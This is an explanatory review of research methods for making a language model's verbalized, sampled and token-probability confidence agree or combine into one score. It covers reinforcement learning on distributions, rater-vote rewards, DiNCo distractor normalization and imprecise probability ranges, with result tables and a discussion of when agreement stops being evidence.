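When a model's verbalized, sampled and token-probability confidence disagree, researchers can train the model until they match or combine them into one score. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee a better result. For example, mixing the verbalized and token distributions made the two agree more often on the top answer but moved the result further from survey answers. Whether a method makes confidence more trustworthy depends largely on the target it uses.

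### Training a model to sample a given distribution

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to sample from distributions that it can already describe. The prompt gives the distribution, such as the share of a country's respondents who chose each survey answer, and asks for one answer drawn from it. The model responds 64 times, and each response $i$ earns a reward that depends on how often the others gave the same answer, $x_i$:

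$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the answer's target probability and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other 63 responses. Suppose the target is 50/50 and the model answers "yes" 48 times and "no" 16 times. Each "yes" gets a reward of −0.49 and each "no" gets +0.52, so training makes "no" more likely. On average, this reward reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target. Giving every response in the group the same score would provide no training signal, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, leaving zero.

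The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 800 prompts about drawing balls from urns and 800 from GlobalOpinionQA. They measured excess total variation distance, the distance between the samples and the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would have by chance. The table gives the median for each test.

| Test | Before training | After training | Llama 3.1 (8B), untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
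| GlobalOpinionQA, new questions | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Book preferences, a task not used in training | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Urns and GlobalOpinionQA, without the probabilities | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Changing the temperature alone reduced the GlobalOpinionQA figure only to 0.25. Training lowered the model's score on MMLU exam questions by 2.1 percentage points.

The improvement makes the model more useful for simulating survey respondents, but is weak evidence about the model's own confidence. In the top two rows, the prompt lists the probability of every answer, so the task requires no knowledge of public opinion. If those probabilities were wrong, a well-trained model would reproduce the error. In the bottom row, the model has to infer the distribution from context, such as the respondent's country. But that row combines opinion questions with questions about urns whose contents the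 prompt describes, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on the opinion questions.

Better sampling also did not improve the distributions the model wrote itself. In a separate experiment with mathematical distributions, Arabi and colleagues had the model list outcomes with probabilities, then drew samples from its lists. The excess distance was about 0.95 before and after training. Many lists were unusable, and larger models write better ones, so this result may apply only to very small models.

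### Training stated confidence on human votes

Lu and colleagues also trained their two models to state confidence that matches the raters' votes on sarcasm, emotion and offensiveness. The models first learned from examples containing a label, a rationale and a confidence. They then went through reinforcement learning, with one reward for the rationale and another for the confidence:

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \bigl|p^{m}_c - p^{h}_c\bigr|.$$

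Here $p^h_c$ is the share of raters who chose label $c$, and $p^m_c$ is the probability implied by the model's answer, so "offensive, 75%" means a 75/25 split. The reward is one minus the total variation distance, which the researchers call the mean absolute error.

If six in ten raters call a comment offensive, "offensive, 60%" earns the full reward of 1, "offensive, 95%" earns 0.65, and "not offensive, 55%" earns 0.85. A hesitant minority answer can therefore earn more than an overconfident majority answer. This makes sense if the aim is to represent how people vote, but not if it is to predict the majority label. The reward can also encourage some overconfidence, as can any reward based on the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the share of a handful of votes.

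The table shows the distance from the raters' votes and the correlation with them, before and after training.

| Task | Qwen3 (8B), distance | Qwen3 (8B), correlation | Llama 3.1 (8B), distance | Llama 3.1 (8B), correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.42 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.70 | 0.39 → 0.13 | 0.20 → 0.76 |
| Emotion | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.66 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.79 |
| Offensiveness | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.72 |

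Most of this improvement did not require the special reward. Ordinary training on examples with labels, rationales and confidence reduced the distances to between 0.13 and 0.19. More accurate labels also contributed, with accuracy on sarcasm rising from about 50% to 86%. The comparison did not include a model that always states the average level of agreement, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from recognising the disputed items.

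Lu and colleagues give three examples of low-agreement items, each with 60% agreement among raters. Qwen3's stated confidence fell from 95% to 75%, from 88% to 64% and from 85% to 66%. In the first example, the model also switched from the minority label to the majority one. These drops bring its confidence closer to the rate of agreement, but all three figures are still above 60%, and three examples are too few to establish an average.

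Training on one task gave limited help with another. After training on offensiveness, Qwen3's distance on sarcasm fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but its correlation with the raters only rose from 0.34 to 0.35. Its accuracy rose to 75%, but about three-quarters of the texts in that dataset were not sarcastic. The model may have become more cautious and more inclined to answer "not sarcastic", without getting better at recognising which texts people disagree about.

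On the tasks used in training, the closer match makes the stated number a more trustworthy estimate of how raters vote, because the votes came from outside the model. But the training also changes what the number means. An output of "60%" from a trained model is an estimate of a share of raters, and the majority of raters could be wrong.

### Teaching a model to report its sampling record

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 (4B) to state in one response what ten samples would reveal. Cacioli publicly registered the plan in advance, including the results that would count as failure.

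The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli counted the correct answers to each question and turned the count into a confidence target, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer with this confidence.

The plan excluded every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence almost every time. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules required stopping the project after this result.

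Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment with all 2,000 questions, including those the model usually got wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the token probabilities of a single response. A control model trained with the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the questions, not from practice with the format.

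The rescued model ranked its answers well, but it stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test questions. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, which implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.18. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. On exam questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The positive result also comes from a single training run on one model, after the planned version had failed.

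Cacioli calls the targets self-consistency, but they count correct samples rather than matching ones, so they require an answer key. A version for contested questions would have to count matching answers. Stated confidence could then predict well what the model will answer next time. But a model that always repeats the prevailing guess about an unproved conjecture would learn to state 95% confidence, and that number would add no information beyond the samples.

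### Dividing confidence among rival answers

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces DiNCo, a method that corrects a model's confidence after the fact, without training the model. It is based on the observation that models tend to accept whatever claim they are shown when they know little about the subject. A model might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

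DiNCo has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate conversation. If $f(c_0)$ is the model's confidence in its main answer and $f(c)$ its confidence in a rival, the normalized confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c w(c)\, f(c)\bigr)}.$$

The weight $w(c)$ is small for rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the method from raising a model's confidence. The final score is the average of the normalized confidence and the share of samples that agree with the main answer. With a budget of ten, the researchers used five rivals and five samples.

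The table gives the ECE, with the AUROC in brackets, for experiments in which models wrote their confidence as a number. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Model and questions | Stated | Sample agreement | Normalized | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B), TriviaQA | 0.310 (0.791) | 0.236 (0.785) | 0.232 (0.870) | 0.117 (0.857) |
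| Llama 3.2 (3B), TriviaQA | 0.226 (0.773) | 0.065 (0.808) | 0.183 (0.825) | 0.037 (0.857) |
| Gemma 3 (4B), TriviaQA | 0.311 (0.731) | 0.303 (0.713) | 0.267 (0.787) | 0.101 (0.791) |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | – | 0.220 (0.750) | 0.213 (0.607) | 0.161 (0.605) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | – | 0.170 (0.748) | 0.208 (0.595) | 0.079 (0.697) |

DiNCo was better calibrated than stated confidence or sample agreement alone in all five rows, but on SimpleQA it was worse than sample agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) later tested ten methods on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, and DiNCo had the worst average rank. On one set of unambiguous questions, its AUROC for GPT-5 was 0.522, compared with 0.776 for plain stated confidence. DiNCo may therefore help small models more than strong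 ones.

Where DiNCo works, it benefits from frequent disagreement between its two parts. For Qwen3 (8B), the answer the model was most likely to generate and the answer it rated most highly matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Sample agreement still performed worse than DiNCo when it used 100 samples instead of 10, so the ratings must have contributed information that further sampling could not.

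Even on factual questions, normalizing can penalize a good answer. Asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3 (8B) answered "a gun", close to the reference answer of "a machine gun", with 100% confidence. But it also gave at least 97% each to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickles. Normalizing reduced its confidence in "a gun" to 17%, which is a reasonable sign that the model was guessing.

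On contested questions, normalizing can help when only one of the competing claims can be true. Suppose a model gives 80% to the claim that a four-day week raises output per worker and separately gives 70% to the claim that it doesn't. Dividing 0.80 by the sum of the ratings, 1.50, gives 53%, which summarizes the two ratings more fairly than 80%.

Normalizing can mislead when several competing answers are defensible. A model asked which policy would be fairest to workers might give 80% each to a shorter week, higher pay and more control over shifts because it rates the case for each as strong. Normalizing reduces each figure to 33%, and adding two equally well-supported policies would reduce it to 20%. The weights don't prevent this, because claims that different policies are the fairest do contradict one another. A reader could mistake the 33% for a sign of ignorance when it mainly reflects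 how many good options the model listed.

Adding sample agreement makes the score harder to interpret. If preference training has made the model choose the shorter week in every sample, DiNCo averages that 100% agreement with 33% and gives a score of 67%. This score doesn't measure the strength of the case for the policy, the share of people who support it or the rate at which the model will choose it.

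The method also assumes that a model's confidence is inflated by about the same factor for every rival. This is doubtful for political positions. If training has taught a model to reject one side regardless of the arguments, the model gives that side a low rating, and normalizing barely lowers its confidence in the other.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

Dai and colleagues used Beta distributions to distinguish a well-founded 50% from one based on hardly any evidence. The theory of imprecise probabilities makes the same distinction by representing a belief with a set of probabilities, and the lowest and highest give the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee whose members have different opinions.

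Yang and colleagues ask a model for two numbers per answer, the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities may not add up to more than 1, and if they do, the model has to try again. The researchers measure imprecision as

$$1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y),$$

where $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lower probability of answer $y$. A model that gives both "yes" and "no" a range of 45% to 55% scores 0.10, while a model that gives both 10% to 90% scores 0.80. The midpoint is 50% in every case. To measure how evenly the model divides its belief, a separate prompt asks it to price a bet on each answer so that the prices add up to one dollar.

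The researchers tested both measures with GPT-5 mini on an artificial task, in which the model used worked examples to infer a rule for changing the letters of a word. They made some letters lower-case at random, which created several valid answers, and varied the number of examples to control how much the model could learn. More randomness made the bets more evenly divided but barely changed the imprecision score. More examples reduced both the imprecision score and the model's errors, while ordinary stated confidence wrongly stayed low. The two measures separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, at least in a task where the researchers controlled both.

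The advantage was smaller on ordinary exam questions. The imprecision score had an AUROC of 0.862 for GPT-5 and 0.786 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.859 and 0.733 for plain stated confidence.

The intended meaning of a range's two ends is also unclear. O'Reilly's *Elicitation*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, warns that asking directly for lower and upper bounds is problematic because the request gives no criterion for choosing them. Two models with the same evidence could answer 40% to 80% and 55% to 65% because they interpret "plausible" differently, and a range from 0% to 100% can never be wrong.

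On a contested question, a model might state a range of 30% to 70% because the evidence is thin or because experts hold views across that range. The prompt would have to specify which of these the model should report, just as it must for a single percentage.

Another version takes the lowest and highest probabilities that one model states in five runs, or that several models state, instead of asking for bounds. A model tends to repeat its mistakes across runs, so a narrow range from one model's runs is weak evidence. The two versions can also give very different ranges, since GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates in Jhang's experiment varied much more within one response than between runs.

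### When agreement stops being evidence

The main objection to training the signals to agree is that users can then no longer check one against another. If an ordinary model states 95% confidence in an answer but gives that answer in only 60% of samples, the user can see that at least one number needs explaining. If the model has learned to report the sampled share as its stated confidence, the user loses this warning even if the model's answers are no better.

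The loss can be calculated for an idealised case in which stated and sampled confidence each have an AUROC of 0.70. If their errors are independent, adding the two scores raises the AUROC to about 0.77, under the same normal-curve assumptions as the earlier calculation for factual questions. If one score is a copy of the other, the AUROC stays at 0.70.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model asked for its confidence in several answers at once can make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, so the total is no evidence that its beliefs are coherent. Asking about each answer separately does test coherence, because the numbers may then not add up to 100%.

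Signals can also be wrong in the same way without being trained to agree, as when a model answers a vague question as if it were clear. Goloburda and colleagues point out that token probabilities can then be high because a generic answer fits several interpretations, so combining them with sample agreement would not reveal the vagueness.

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against an outside target, such as raters' votes on new comments, the answers to new trivia questions, or the outcomes of forecast events. These tests work equally well whether or not the model has been trained to make its signals agree. Lu and colleagues and Cacioli both ran such tests and found improvements, but the gains were smaller on tasks outside the training data, so a model needs a new check for each kind of question.

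This reply is weakest where no outside target exists, as with the claim that a four-day week is fairer to workers. In such cases, a gap between the original model's stated and sampled confidence is one of the few signs that its confidence depends on how researchers measure it. Training the model to close the gap would remove that sign without answering the question, so researchers who do this should keep the original model's scores for comparison.
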